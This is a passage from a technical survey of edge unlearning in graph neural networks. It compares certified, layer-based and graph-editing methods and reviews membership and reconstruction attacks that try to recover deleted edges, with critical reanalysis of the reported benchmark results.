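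The speed-ups apply to single requests. If 100 requests are spread randomly across 100 parts, about 63 parts need retraining, which removes most of the speed-up. An operator that handles requests in monthly batches would gain little from dividing its graph.

### Changing the graph and leaving the weights alone

*Unlink to Unlearn* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposes deleting the edge from the stored graph without changing the model's weights. The model then answers queries using the new graph. The deletion takes the same short time however large the graph is.

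In tests on models that predict missing links, 5% of the training edges were removed. On a large version of Cora, a graph convolutional network then had an AUC of 0.965 on held-out edges, compared with 0.967 for the retrained model. On a graph of scientific collaborations with more than two million edges, the AUCs were 0.987 and 0.985, respectively. The average gap across four graphs and three kinds of GNN was about 0.001.

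An edge can influence any weight in a GNN, because training computes the error from outputs that depended on the edge. Tan and colleagues argue that blocking messages across the edge is enough, because most of the weights are in the step that updates each node and that step doesn't use edges. But those weights are still trained on that error. Tan and colleagues also suggest that removing a few edges may hardly change the trained weights, which is a better reason and fits their results. If so, an operator has little to correct, but it would need to retrain the model without the edges to confirm this for its own graph.

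### Correcting the weights in one step

In certified edge unlearning, Wu, Shen and colleagues estimate how retraining would change the weights and make that change in a single step. The operator has to prepare for this before any request arrives, by training with a modified loss. A loss is the number that training tries to make as small as possible, usually a measure of the model's errors. If $\theta$ is the list of all weights, the modified loss is

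$$L_b(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + b^{\top}\theta$$

The middle term penalizes large weights. The last term multiplies each weight by a random number from the list $b$ and sums the results, which tilts the loss slightly in a random direction.

When a request arrives, the operator calculates how the deletion changes the slope of the loss at the current weights. Only the affected nodes contribute to this change, which is why the k-hop range matters. The operator then makes a Newton step, a standard way of finding the lowest point of a curve:

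$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - H^{-1} g$$

Here $g$ is the change in slope and $H$ is a table of the loss's curvature. With a single weight, we divide $g$ by $H$ to get the size of the step. Suppose the weight is 2, where the old loss has its minimum and zero slope. Without the edge, the slope there is 0.4 and the curvature is 2, so the weight moves by 0.4/2, from 2 to 1.8. If the loss is a parabola and the deletion doesn't change its curvature, retraining would also end at exactly 1.8. Otherwise, a small slope remains.

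For a model with many weights, $H$ is very large. Wu, Shen and colleagues put it at about 100,000 by 100,000 entries for CS, or 50 GB. They avoid storing it by approximating $H^{-1}g$ in repeated small steps.

The leftover slope could reveal information about the deleted edges, and the random tilt $b$ is there to hide it. Weights with a small leftover slope are exactly the weights that retraining would have produced with a slightly different $b$. If $b$ varies by much more than the size of that slope, an observer can hardly tell whether the model was updated or retrained.

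### What the certificate promises

Let $\theta_u$ be the weights after unlearning and $\theta_r$ the weights after retraining. Both are random, because $b$ is. An unlearning method is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every forget set and every set $T$ of possible weights,

$$\Pr[\theta_u \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\theta_r \in T] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[\theta_r \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\theta_u \in T] + \delta$$

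Any result must be about as likely after unlearning as after retraining. ε limits the ratio of the two probabilities, and δ allows a small extra difference. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, a result that has a 10% chance after retraining must have between a 3.7% and 27.2% chance after unlearning. The formula resembles the one for edge differential privacy, but it compares two ways of removing the same edges, while edge differential privacy compares graphs with and without an edge.

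The certificate therefore guarantees only that the updated model is close to the retrained one, not that nobody can infer the edge. If an attacker can guess a friendship from the retrained model, they can guess it just as easily from the updated model, even when ε and δ are both zero. The certificate also covers only the weights, so the operator still has to delete the edge from the stored graph.

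A smaller ε requires more noise. The spread of $b$ must be $c/\varepsilon$ times a proven upper limit on the leftover slope, where $c$ depends on δ and is about 4.4 for δ = 0.0001. Wu, Shen and colleagues report that accuracy on CS fell from 0.925 to 0.9 as ε rose from 0.1 to 10, and they attribute this to a larger ε adding more noise. A larger ε adds less noise under their own theorem, so either their explanation or the labelling of their results must be wrong.

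The proof also needs the loss to be strictly convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, so that a small slope means the weights are close to that point. The loss of an ordinary GNN has many valleys, and a small slope might only show that the weights are near the bottom of a different valley from the one retraining would reach. Certified methods therefore use linear models, which leave out the non-linear function between layers. Message passing then reduces to a fixed calculation on the features, followed by one table of weights. Wu, Shen and colleagues also ran their method on GNNs with up to four hidden layers, but without a guarantee.

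Linear models can be less accurate than graph convolutional networks. In the tests by D'Angelo and colleagues, the gap was 1.2 points on Flickr, 11.5 on DBLP and 22.5 on ogbn-arxiv. The ogbn-arxiv gap is probably due in part to how they trained the linear model, which reached only 30.6%. A linear model in Yi and Wei's *Scalable and Certifiable Graph Unlearning* (2024) reached 57.8% on the same graph.

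The upper limit on the leftover slope can also be too loose to use. The general formula that Wu, Shen and colleagues prove includes the factor $1/\lambda^4$, which is 100 million at their setting of λ = 0.01, so they calculate a much tighter limit from the actual graph. Each new request adds to the total, so a steady stream of requests will eventually make retraining necessary even with a certified method. In Yi and Wei's version, the operator has to retrain once the total exceeds a preset budget.

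### Speed on small and very large graphs

With linear models, the correction by Wu, Shen and colleagues was 11.4 times faster than retraining on Cora, 6.4 times faster on Citeseer and 16.2 times faster on CS. With deeper GNNs, it was up to 5.2 times faster. They removed up to 1,000 random edges from the two citation graphs and up to 10,000 from CS. Accuracy on CS was 0.90 to 0.91 both after the correction and after retraining with the same noise, compared with 0.93 without noise. Retraining takes seconds on graphs of this size, so the time saved has little practical value.

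On larger graphs, most of the training time goes into message passing. ogbn-papers100M, a citation graph with 111 million papers and 1.6 billion links, is an extreme case. For a two-layer linear model, Yi and Wei measured more than 6,000 seconds for message passing and less than 80 for fitting the weights. Earlier certified methods speed up only the weight fitting. They repeat the message passing over the whole graph for every request, so they are almost as slow as retraining.

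Yi and Wei's method, ScaleGUN, updates the message passing only where it has changed. For each node, it keeps a record of any small amount the node has not yet passed on to its neighbours. When an edge is deleted, ScaleGUN corrects these amounts for the two nodes it joined and their neighbours, then passes on only the amounts that exceed a threshold, so the change stops spreading after a short distance. The ignored amounts cause a small error in each node's values. Yi and Wei prove a limit on that error and include it in the certificate.

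The table gives the average time in seconds to remove one batch of edges from a linear model. Yi and Wei chose edges that join nodes with few links, because they expected these edges to affect the weights most.

| | Edges per batch | Retraining | Wu, Shen and colleagues' method | ScaleGUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ogbn-arxiv | 25 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| ogbn-products | 1,000 | 102 | 89 | 12 |
| ogbn-papers100M | 2,000 | 6,764 | not tested | 55 |

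In a separate test, ScaleGUN removed 5,000 random edges from ogbn-papers100M in 20 seconds, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001. Retraining took 1.91 hours, of which 1.89 were message passing.

Almost all of this saving comes from the faster message passing. ScaleGUN needed only 5 of its 20 seconds to update the nodes' values. An operator could make the same update and then spend less than 80 seconds fitting new weights from scratch, with no Newton step and no leftover slope to hide. The nodes' values would still contain the small error, but the weights would come entirely from the updated graph. For linear models, this kind of fast retraining may be better than unlearning.

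In Yi and Wei's tests, accuracy was nearly the same with ScaleGUN as with retraining. After they removed 10,000 edges from ogbn-papers100M, it was 59.15% with ScaleGUN and 59.26% with retraining. However, getting a certificate can mean using a less accurate model. On ogbn-products, the certified linear model scored about 56%, while a version with a two-layer neural network after the message passing scored about 74%. ScaleGUN can update that version too, but the proof doesn't cover it.

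### Learned deletion layers

GNNDelete, which Cheng, Dasoulas and colleagues (2023) designed for any kind of GNN, leaves the original weights as they are and adds a small trainable layer after each existing one. The new layers alter the values of nodes close to a deleted edge and pass all other values through unchanged. The operator trains them to meet two objectives at once:

- **Deleted edge consistency.** The values of the two nodes that the edge joined should look like those of two nodes picked at random.
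- **Neighbourhood influence.** The values of nearby nodes should stay close to what they were before the deletion.

If $h$ stands for a node's values before unlearning and $h'$ for its values afterwards, the loss for a deleted edge between $u$ and $v$ is

$$\lambda\,\big\lVert (h'_u, h'_v) - (h_p, h_q) \big\rVert^2 + (1-\lambda) \sum_{w} \lVert h'_w - h_w \rVert^2$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the random nodes and $w$ runs over the nodes around the edge. This version leaves out the averaging over nodes and edges. The λ here sets the balance between the two objectives and has nothing to do with the λ in certified unlearning. On WordNet18, a graph of relations between words, Cheng and colleagues report that GNNDelete took 12.3 times less time than retraining.

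Both objectives can move the model away from what retraining would produce. The first makes people who were linked look like strangers, which retraining usually wouldn't do. Tan and colleagues found that when GNNDelete removed 5% of the edges, the predicted probability fell for 92.4% of the edges that were supposed to stay. They also point out that the second objective preserves values the model computed while the deleted edge was still in the graph, and those values can still reflect the edge.

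The 2025 paper by Ding and colleagues changes the first objective. It compares the two nodes with pairs from their shared neighbourhood, so they can stay as similar as nearby nodes usually are.

In tests by D'Angelo and colleagues, GNNDelete often made the model much less accurate. After it removed 5% of the edges, accuracy was 34.6% on Amazon Photo, compared with 90.3% for the retrained model, and 22.6% on ogbn-arxiv, compared with 53.3%. The loss was smaller in Tan and colleagues' link prediction tests, where the AUC on the large version of Cora was 0.922, compared with 0.967 after retraining.

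Another weakness of GNNDelete is that it leaves the original weights in the model, so anyone with a copy can remove the added layers and restore the model as it was before the request. An operator that keeps the model on its own servers can prevent outsiders from doing this, but the operator still holds whatever the weights learned from the edge.

### When retraining is faster

*Lethe*, the benchmark by D'Angelo and colleagues, compares 15 unlearning methods with retraining. On Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, most methods took about as long as retraining, and some took longer. Where a method was faster, it usually saved less than a second, which differences in hardware or software could easily explain. This is partly because, when most nodes are within two hops of a deleted edge, a method that recalculates only the affected nodes still has to process most of the graph.

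The certified methods also did badly on larger graphs when the forget set was 5% of the edges. D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that with a forget set this large, the methods take too long for all but the smallest datasets, and often longer than retraining.

This doesn't contradict the 20-second result for ScaleGUN, because 5,000 edges are only 0.0003% of ogbn-papers100M. If the five seconds that ScaleGUN spent updating the nodes' values grew in proportion to the number of deleted edges, retraining would be faster beyond about 7 million edges, or 0.4% of the graph. Few operators would receive that many requests at once. The ScaleGUN result is more relevant for an operator with a very large graph and a few thousand requests a month, if a linear model is accurate enough.

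Jain, Kalvani and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Is Graph Unlearning Ready for Practice?*, using a benchmark that mainly tested node removal. They found that most methods are not yet practical for large graphs, and they recommend retraining in many settings. Some methods ran out of memory, including GNNDelete on ogbn-arxiv, which has 169,000 nodes. They also note that some methods, including GNNDelete, can't take in new training data after a deletion, so a social network that updates its model as members join couldn't use them.

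### Why accuracy is a poor test

Many papers on edge unlearning judge a method by whether the changed model classifies nodes about as accurately as one retrained without the deleted edges. To test how informative this comparison is, D'Angelo and colleagues retrained models after removing up to half of the edges. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| | All edges | 5% removed | 20% removed | 50% removed |
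|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Computers, graph convolutional network | 79.7 | 81.1 | 81.6 | 75.2 |
| Amazon Photo, graph convolutional network | 91.0 | 89.1 | 90.3 | 88.1 |
| DBLP, graph convolutional network | 82.5 | 82.6 | 83.1 | 82.3 |
| Amazon Computers, GIN | 42.7 | 43.8 | 25.0 | 36.6 |

For the graph convolutional networks, removing half the edges reduced accuracy by less than five points, and removing 5% sometimes increased it. Node features contain much of the information the model needs, and the remaining edges can often make up for the missing ones. A method that left the forget set's entire influence in the weights could therefore pass this accuracy test. Unlink to Unlearn isn't designed to change the weights, yet its accuracy was within about three points of the retrained model's on the five graphs for which D'Angelo and colleagues report detailed results.

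GIN, a GNN that adds up neighbours' values without adjusting for their number, seems more sensitive to edge deletion, which D'Angelo and colleagues attribute to the lack of adjustment. But GIN's accuracy was lower with 20% of the edges removed than with 50%, and on Amazon Photo it rose by 8.2 points when 5% were removed. Much of this variation probably comes from unstable training, and a change that large would hide any effect of the deletion.

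Comparing individual predictions is more informative than comparing accuracy. Two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on as many as 20% of the nodes if they make their mistakes in different places. Jain and colleagues therefore also measure how often the unlearned and retrained models give a node the same class, and how far apart their scores are. These measures can reveal that a method fails to imitate retraining, but two models can also differ because they started from different random weights. An operator should retrain several times to find out how much difference to expect from chance.

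Accuracy is still useful for detecting damage to a model. Measuring it revealed the collapse of GNNDelete and the accuracy GraphEraser loses by dividing the graph. An operator should measure accuracy before deploying a changed model, but has to try to recover a deleted edge to find out whether the model has forgotten it.

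## What attackers can still infer after an edge is removed

D'Angelo and colleagues tried to recover deleted edges from models changed by each of the 15 unlearning methods in their benchmark, and from a model retrained without those edges. Their most effective attack did about as well against the retrained model as against the original. Most of what an attacker can infer after a deletion therefore seems to come from the data that remains. Some unlearning methods also make a deleted edge easier to find, and comparing the model's outputs before and after the deletion can do the same.

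### Three attacks on the changed model

The attacker in these tests can query the changed model and has the whole remaining graph, including the nodes' features. They get a list of node pairs, half of them deleted edges and half random pairs that never had a link, and have to tell the two apart. Every query runs on the remaining graph, so no message can cross a deleted edge. D'Angelo and colleagues adapted three existing attacks:

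- Link stealing ranks pairs by the cosine distance between the two nodes' output scores.
- LinkTeller ranks them by how strongly one node's features influence the other node's output.
- UMIA looks at single nodes. It checks whether the model's error on nodes near a deleted edge differs from its error on test nodes.

UMIA revealed almost nothing about the edges. Against graph convolutional networks, it nearly always scored between 0.48 and 0.53, whether or not the edges had been unlearned. This is unsurprising because the attack never compares the two ends of an edge.

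Link stealing was more successful. The table gives its AUC against graph convolutional networks after 5% of the edges, chosen from well-connected regions, were removed. The last column shows the highest score among the 12 unlearning methods that work on these networks.

| | Original model | Retrained model | Highest after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Photo | 0.639 | 0.635 | 0.867 (UNSIR) |
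| Amazon Computers | 0.525 | 0.587 | 0.839 (SCRUB) |
| DBLP | 0.733 | 0.729 | 0.865 (GNNDelete) |
| Flickr | 0.746 | 0.765 | 0.855 (SalUn) |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.833 (two methods) |

Retraining barely reduced the attack's success on any of these graphs. On Flickr and Amazon Computers, the attack even scored higher against the retrained model than against the original. Removing an edge shouldn't make it easier to find, so these increases are probably chance differences between training runs. D'Angelo and colleagues trained each model only once per setting. The 0.062 increase on Amazon Computers suggests how far a score can move by chance.

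### What the retrained model's score means

Any success against the retrained model has to come from the features, the labels and the remaining edges. The attacker in these tests already has the features and the remaining edges, and with some labels could train a similar model. The attack's score against the retrained model is therefore roughly what the attacker could achieve without querying the operator, and access to the original model gave no measurable advantage.

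In a further test on Amazon Photo, link stealing depended heavily on the remaining edges. When the attacker could use none of them in queries, the attack's score fell to 0.518 against the original model and 0.547 against the retrained one, both close to guessing. With a quarter of them, it rose to 0.641 and 0.673, and half gave almost the same result. If the weights had stored the deleted edges in a form this attack could detect, some of the signal should have remained without the graph. However, a GNN predicts poorly without any edges, which could hide a weak trace of the deleted ones.

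These tests don't rule out memorisation. An AUC averages over thousands of edges, so a few that stand out would hardly change it. D'Angelo and colleagues don't report how many deleted edges pass a strict threshold.

A more sensitive test would account for how predictable each pair is. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026), which studies ordinary training examples, compares a model's confidence in an example with the average confidence of four models trained without it. For edges, a tester could measure how similar two nodes' scores are in the changed model, then compare that with the average similarity across several models retrained without the edge. A consistent difference would be evidence of a trace of the edge in the weights.

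*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) uses the kind of attack that UMIA adapts, but only as a baseline. Its other attack learns from separately trained models, and the paper averages the results over 5,120 models under attack. A similar evaluation for edges would take a lot of computation on a large graph but would be easy on Cora, where training takes seconds.

The tests may also understate what the remaining data reveals after an ordinary request. Removing 5% of the edges at once eliminates many of the common neighbours that would help an attacker. When one person asks to have one friendship deleted, nearly all of that evidence remains.

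### Unlearning methods that add a signal

Several methods made the deleted edges much easier to find. UNSIR, which damages the model with noise and then repairs it on the remaining data, raised the link-stealing score on Amazon Photo from 0.639 to 0.867. Without any edges to use in queries, the attacker still scored 0.776 against UNSIR's model, compared with 0.547 against the retrained model and 0.518 against the original. Since the queries contained no edges, the extra signal must be in the weights, and the low score against the original model shows that UNSIR added it.

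The signal may reveal which nodes lost edges but not which of them were linked to each other. In this test, the deleted edges join unusually well-connected nodes, while the unlinked pairs are random. An attack could therefore succeed by recognising well-connected nodes that unlearning had affected. A fairer test would use unlinked pairs whose nodes have as many links and common neighbours as those joined by the deleted edges.

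D'Angelo and colleagues also mention the option of comparing deleted edges with held-out edges, which are real links the model never trained on. Both groups would be about equally predictable from the remaining data, so an attacker who could tell them apart would have found a trace of training or of unlearning.

The link-stealing scores also don't show whether the two nodes that a deleted edge connected became unusually similar or unusually different, because the benchmark reverses any ranking that scores below 0.5. A real attacker would have to work out which had happened, perhaps by running the same unlearning method on another graph.

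### Edges that stay exposed to LinkTeller

To choose which edges to remove, D'Angelo and colleagues introduced WalkCentrality, a measure of how much message passing happens around an edge. For an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ in a network with $k$ layers, it is

$$s_0(i)\,s_{k-1}(j) + s_1(i)\,s_{k-2}(j) + \dots + s_{k-1}(i)\,s_0(j)$$

where $s_t(i)$ is the total weight of all routes of $t$ steps that end at node $i$, using Kipf and Welling's link weights. Staying at a node counts as a step, and $s_0$ is always 1. In each product, the first factor measures how much signal reaches $i$, and the second how much spreads from $j$ in the steps that are left.

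With two layers, the formula reduces to $r_i + r_j$, where $r_i$ is the total weight that node $i$ gives to itself and its neighbours in one layer. On the four-node path a–b–c–d, $r$ is 0.91 for the two end nodes and 1.07 for the two in the middle. The edge b–c therefore scores 2.15, and a–b scores 1.98.

D'Angelo and colleagues expect a high-scoring edge to be redundant because the two nodes it connects receive so much other signal. In their tests, removing a low-scoring edge changed the internal values of the nodes it connected five to seven times as much as removing a high-scoring one.

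LinkTeller found the low-scoring edges much more easily than the high-scoring ones. When the forget set consisted of low-scoring edges, the attack's AUC was about 0.75 to 0.85 on every graph except Flickr, whichever unlearning method the operator used. For high-scoring edges, the AUC was between 0.38 and 0.64. D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that removing a low-scoring edge leaves a detectable trace that existing methods can't erase.

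Their appendix also gives LinkTeller's AUC against the retrained model, which makes that explanation unlikely:

| Edges removed | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| DBLP, low WalkCentrality | 0.748 | 0.749 |
| DBLP, within one research community | 0.679 | 0.677 |
| DBLP, high WalkCentrality | 0.454 | 0.459 |
| ogbn-arxiv, low WalkCentrality | 0.791 | 0.771 |
| ogbn-arxiv, oldest citations | 0.718 | 0.719 |
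| ogbn-arxiv, high WalkCentrality | 0.636 | 0.628 |

The retrained weights contain no trace of the deleted edges, yet LinkTeller still finds those edges almost as easily. It can't measure how far the deletion moved each edge's two endpoints, because it queries the model only after the deletion.

A more likely cause is that the two nodes still share neighbours. In a two-layer model, once the edge between them is deleted, one node can influence the other only through a shared neighbour. Most random pairs in a sparse graph share no neighbours, so neither node influences the other. If half of the pairs whose edges were deleted still shared a neighbour and almost no random pairs did, LinkTeller's AUC would be about 0.75.

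An edge can have a high WalkCentrality even when no other path can replace it. Suppose a hub has 99 neighbours, none of which has any other link. Each of the hub's edges scores about 7.6, far more than any edge on the four-node path. But once the operator deletes one, nothing connects that neighbour to the rest of the graph, so LinkTeller measures no influence between it and the hub, and the deleted edge is hard to find.

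Some LinkTeller scores are also so low that they need another explanation. Against linear models on Flickr, its AUC was 0.082 for the original model and 0.059 for the retrained one. An attacker who reversed the ranking would get 0.918 and 0.941, so *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (2026) measures an attack by its distance from 0.5 in either direction. Message passing in a two-layer model can't easily produce such low scores, because most random pairs of nodes should have zero influence and the influence across a deleted edge can't be lower than that. The cause may be a measurement problem, such as rounding errors.

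Memorisation is more plausible in a model that predicts links, such as a friend recommender, because the model is trained to predict each training edge. For link prediction on DBLP, LinkTeller's AUC fell from 0.719 against the original model to 0.674 against the retrained one when the deleted edges had high WalkCentrality. It fell from 0.757 to 0.741 when they had low WalkCentrality, and on Amazon Photo it didn't fall. The 0.045 drop on DBLP could be a real trace of the deleted edges in the original model, but it is smaller than the unexplained gap on Amazon Computers. Repeating the training several times would help settle the question.

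### Guessing or the retrained model as the target

D'Angelo and colleagues treat an attack score of 0.5 as ideal, as Jain and colleagues did in their benchmark. They use the retrained model to check whether the changed model behaves as it should, and they measure privacy separately with the attacks. This makes sense for someone who requested the deletion to hide a relationship, because that person has little reason to care whether an attacker inferred it from the weights or from friends in common.

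A method can lower an attack's score to 0.5 by ruining the model. Tan and colleagues tested gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to increase the model's error on the deleted edges. On Pubmed, it lowered the score of a membership attack against a graph convolutional network to 0.500. But the network's AUC for predicting links fell to 0.375, worse than guessing, while the retrained model scored 0.970. GNNDelete lowered the score for link stealing on Amazon Photo to 0.530, but it cut the model's accuracy there by more than half.

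The retrained models that Tan and colleagues tested scored between 0.515 and 0.624 under their membership attack. The nodes at either end of a deleted edge usually still resemble each other, so the researchers argue that an unlearning method shouldn't treat them like a random pair. To do so, a model would have to ignore real similarities between the two people those nodes represent, and probably between their friends.

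The retrained model is therefore the better standard for judging an unlearning method. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* uses it this way, averaging a method's distance from retraining over several accuracy measures and one attack score. The gap between the retrained model's attack score and 0.5 is still worth reporting because it shows the person how much of their exposure unlearning can't remove.

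Comparing leakage from unlearned and retrained models fairly requires an attack that isn't better tuned to one of them. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports that retrained models sometimes appeared to leak more than unlearned ones. The attack was trained on retrained models, which gave it an advantage against them.

The choice of retrained model also matters for certified methods. On Amazon Photo, link stealing scored 0.621 after CGU, a certified method for linear models, compared with 0.538 for the original linear model and 0.542 for the retrained one. A certificate that makes two sets of weights hard to tell apart also limits how differently an attack can perform on them, because the attack's result depends only on the weights, the graph and the queries. This contradicts D'Angelo and colleagues' explanation that the certificate limits differences in the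 weights but not in what attacks can exploit.

A mismatch in training is a better explanation. CGU's model was 92.4% accurate, against 87.3% for the original, so it was probably not a slightly corrected copy of the original. A certificate guarantees that the unlearned model is close to one retrained with the same noise and settings, and the benchmark seems to have used a different model. The method by Wu, Shen and colleagues gave exactly the same link-stealing scores as the original linear model on all five graphs.

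### TrendAttack

*Unlearning Inversion Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents TrendAttack, an attack designed to find deleted edges. The attacker sees the model only after the deletion. For each pair of nodes, they need the features, the output scores, and some of the remaining neighbours with their scores. They also need another graph similar to the operator's. They train a GNN on that graph, unlearn some of its edges, and practise telling pairs that are or were linked from pairs that never were.

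TrendAttack relies on a pattern in the model's confidence, which is the highest class probability it gives a node. On Cora and Citeseer, average confidence was clearly lower for nodes that had just lost an edge than for the nodes around them. Losing a neighbour of the same class could cause this, because it leaves the model with less evidence for the node's class.

Most older attacks use one similarity threshold for all pairs, which works poorly for deleted edges. Zhang and colleagues measured the similarity between nodes' output scores on Cora after applying GIF, an unlearning method that estimates how retraining would change the weights. The average was 0.80 for remaining edges, 0.66 for deleted edges and 0.20 for pairs that were never linked. TrendAttack can use a lower threshold when the nodes seem to have lost an edge.

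The attacker looks for such nodes by comparing each node's confidence with a weighted sum of its neighbours' confidence, then repeating the calculation one step further out. TrendAttack records only whether the value rises or falls at each step and adds this to an existing similarity attack.

The table gives AUCs after GIF removed a random 5% of the edges. The older attack is a version of He and colleagues' 2020 attack that uses node features, part of the graph and another dataset.

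| | Deleted edges, older attack | Deleted edges, TrendAttack | Remaining edges, older attack | Remaining edges, TrendAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.829 | 0.853 |
| Citeseer | 0.737 | 0.841 | 0.840 | 0.843 |
| Pubmed | 0.825 | 0.952 | 0.896 | 0.954 |
| LastFM | 0.847 | 0.908 | 0.904 | 0.913 |

TrendAttack found deleted edges almost as easily as edges that had not been deleted. Its result on Pubmed was also nearly the same after two other unlearning methods, at 0.955 for certified edge unlearning and 0.953 for gradient ascent.

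Zhang and colleagues didn't test a retrained model, so their results can't show that unlearning failed. The three methods change the weights in different ways, and the similar scores suggest that the signal comes from something the methods share, such as the missing edge in the graph or the remaining data.

For a linear model, Zhang and colleagues divide an edge's effect on a node's output into a part that comes directly from the graph and a part that comes through the weights. The direct part affects only the two nodes the edge connects, and it would also change if the operator retrained. The theory suggests that these two nodes are affected most, but it doesn't prove that the model becomes less confident about them. Zhang and colleagues treat that as a reasonable assumption and support it with experiments.

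The confidence comparison may also measure how many links a node has, because the weights in the sum don't add up to 1. If a node has nine neighbours with no other links, each has a weight of 1/3, so the sum is three times their average confidence. If a node's only neighbour has nine links, the sum is a third of that neighbour's confidence. Whether the value rises or falls can therefore depend more on the number of links than on confidence.

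Edges chosen at random tend to end at well-connected nodes, while unlinked pairs chosen at random mostly join nodes with fewer connections. This difference could help the attack even if nobody had unlearned anything. It might explain why TrendAttack also raised the AUC for remaining edges on Pubmed from 0.896 to 0.954. It doesn't as easily explain the results on Citeseer, where only the deleted edges became much easier to find.

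Zhang and colleagues also tested two link predictors that never query the operator's model. The predictors scored only 0.650 and 0.666 on deleted edges in Pubmed, so the team concluded that link prediction alone can't recover deleted edges. But in the 2024 study of inductive models by Wu, He and colleagues, a classifier that used only node features scored 0.876 on Pubmed. Although the two studies used different test pairs, an outsider could probably do much better without querying the model than Zhang's link predictors did.

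### Comparing the model before and after a deletion

An attacker who saved the model's answers before a deletion can look for what changed. Take the path a–b–c–d again, with a feature of 1 for a and 0 for the others, and two layers of plain averaging. Deleting a–b changes the outputs as follows:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0 |
| After | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
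| Size of change | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0 |

To find a deleted edge, an attacker only needs to send the model the same ordinary queries before and after the deletion and compare the outputs. The two largest changes are at the nodes the edge connected. Someone who could also alter node features might have found the edge with LinkTeller before the deletion, but they would still learn from the comparison that it has since been removed.

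The deletion method affects how clear this signal is. Unlink to Unlearn leaves the weights unchanged, so nodes outside the model's message-passing range of the deleted edge keep exactly the same scores. The nodes whose scores change therefore reveal the area around the edge. Retraining from new random weights shifts scores throughout the graph, which should make the edge harder to locate.

Retraining doesn't always hide a deletion. *Graph Unlearning via Embedding Reconstruction* (2025) tests an attacker who assumes the deleted nodes are those whose outputs changed most. When the operator retrained a graph attention network on Citeseer, the attack's AUC was still 0.07 away from the chance level of 0.5.

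In *GraphToxin*, Song and Palanisamy (2025) found that their membership attack, which used changes in output scores, worked better after retraining than after two approximate unlearning methods, possibly because approximate methods change the model less. Both studies deleted whole nodes, so the ranking could be different for single edges.

Song and Palanisamy's main attack, GraphToxin, tries to reconstruct a deleted node together with the features of its neighbours. In its strongest form, the attacker has the gradients of the model before and after the deletion, as a company hosting both versions might. A gradient lists how the model's error would change with each weight. The attacker also knows the number of nodes and edges in each version and the classes of the nodes they want to reconstruct, but needs no part of the graph itself. The attack has three steps:

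1. Subtract the gradient of the new model from that of the old one.
2. Make up a graph of the right size with random features.
3. Adjust the features until the made-up graph produces the same difference in gradients.

Very different graphs can produce almost the same difference between the model before and after the deletion. To choose among them, GraphToxin also uses the curvature of the error and favours graphs in which linked nodes have similar features. An attacker who can only query the two versions of the model trains a copy of each and uses the copies' gradients.

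On Cora, GraphToxin reconstructed nodes after the operator had fully retrained the model without one random node. The original model gave 69% of the reconstructed nodes the same class as the real ones, compared with 6% when the features were random. The reconstructed features also had 38% less error than random ones. On Amazon Photo, the classes matched for 86% of nodes, but the reconstructed features were slightly further from the real ones than random features were.

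The matching classes are weaker evidence than they seem, because the attacker already knew the true classes. When the operator deletes one node, the shape of the deleted piece is also fixed in advance, so this test measures how well the attack recovers features, not links. It therefore provides little evidence about whether GraphToxin could recover a single deleted friendship between two people who remain in the graph. Song and Palanisamy also reconstruct links when several nodes are deleted at once, but that is a different task.

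Retraining a model without a deleted edge doesn't stop an attacker who kept a copy of the old model from comparing the two, and the old one may contain information that the new one lacks. After a deletion, the operator should therefore delete old versions of the model and its gradients, including backups. The operator can't delete answers that customers have already saved, which is another reason to release many changes together.

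### Which leaks a deletion closes

The effect of a deletion depends on how the operator carries it out:

| Source of the leak | Edge deleted from every stored graph | Model also retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Messages across the edge | Closed | Closed |
| A trace in the weights | Still open | Closed |
| Remaining features and links | Still open | Still open |
| Comparison with saved answers or an old model | May open | May open |

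An operator can usually wait longer to retrain the model than to delete an edge from the stored graph, because the benchmark showed little sign that the original weights revealed deleted edges. Link-prediction models may be an exception. An operator that uses a faster unlearning method should attack both the unlearned model and several retrained ones. A much higher attack score on the unlearned model would suggest that the method had failed to remove a trace of the edge or had added one.
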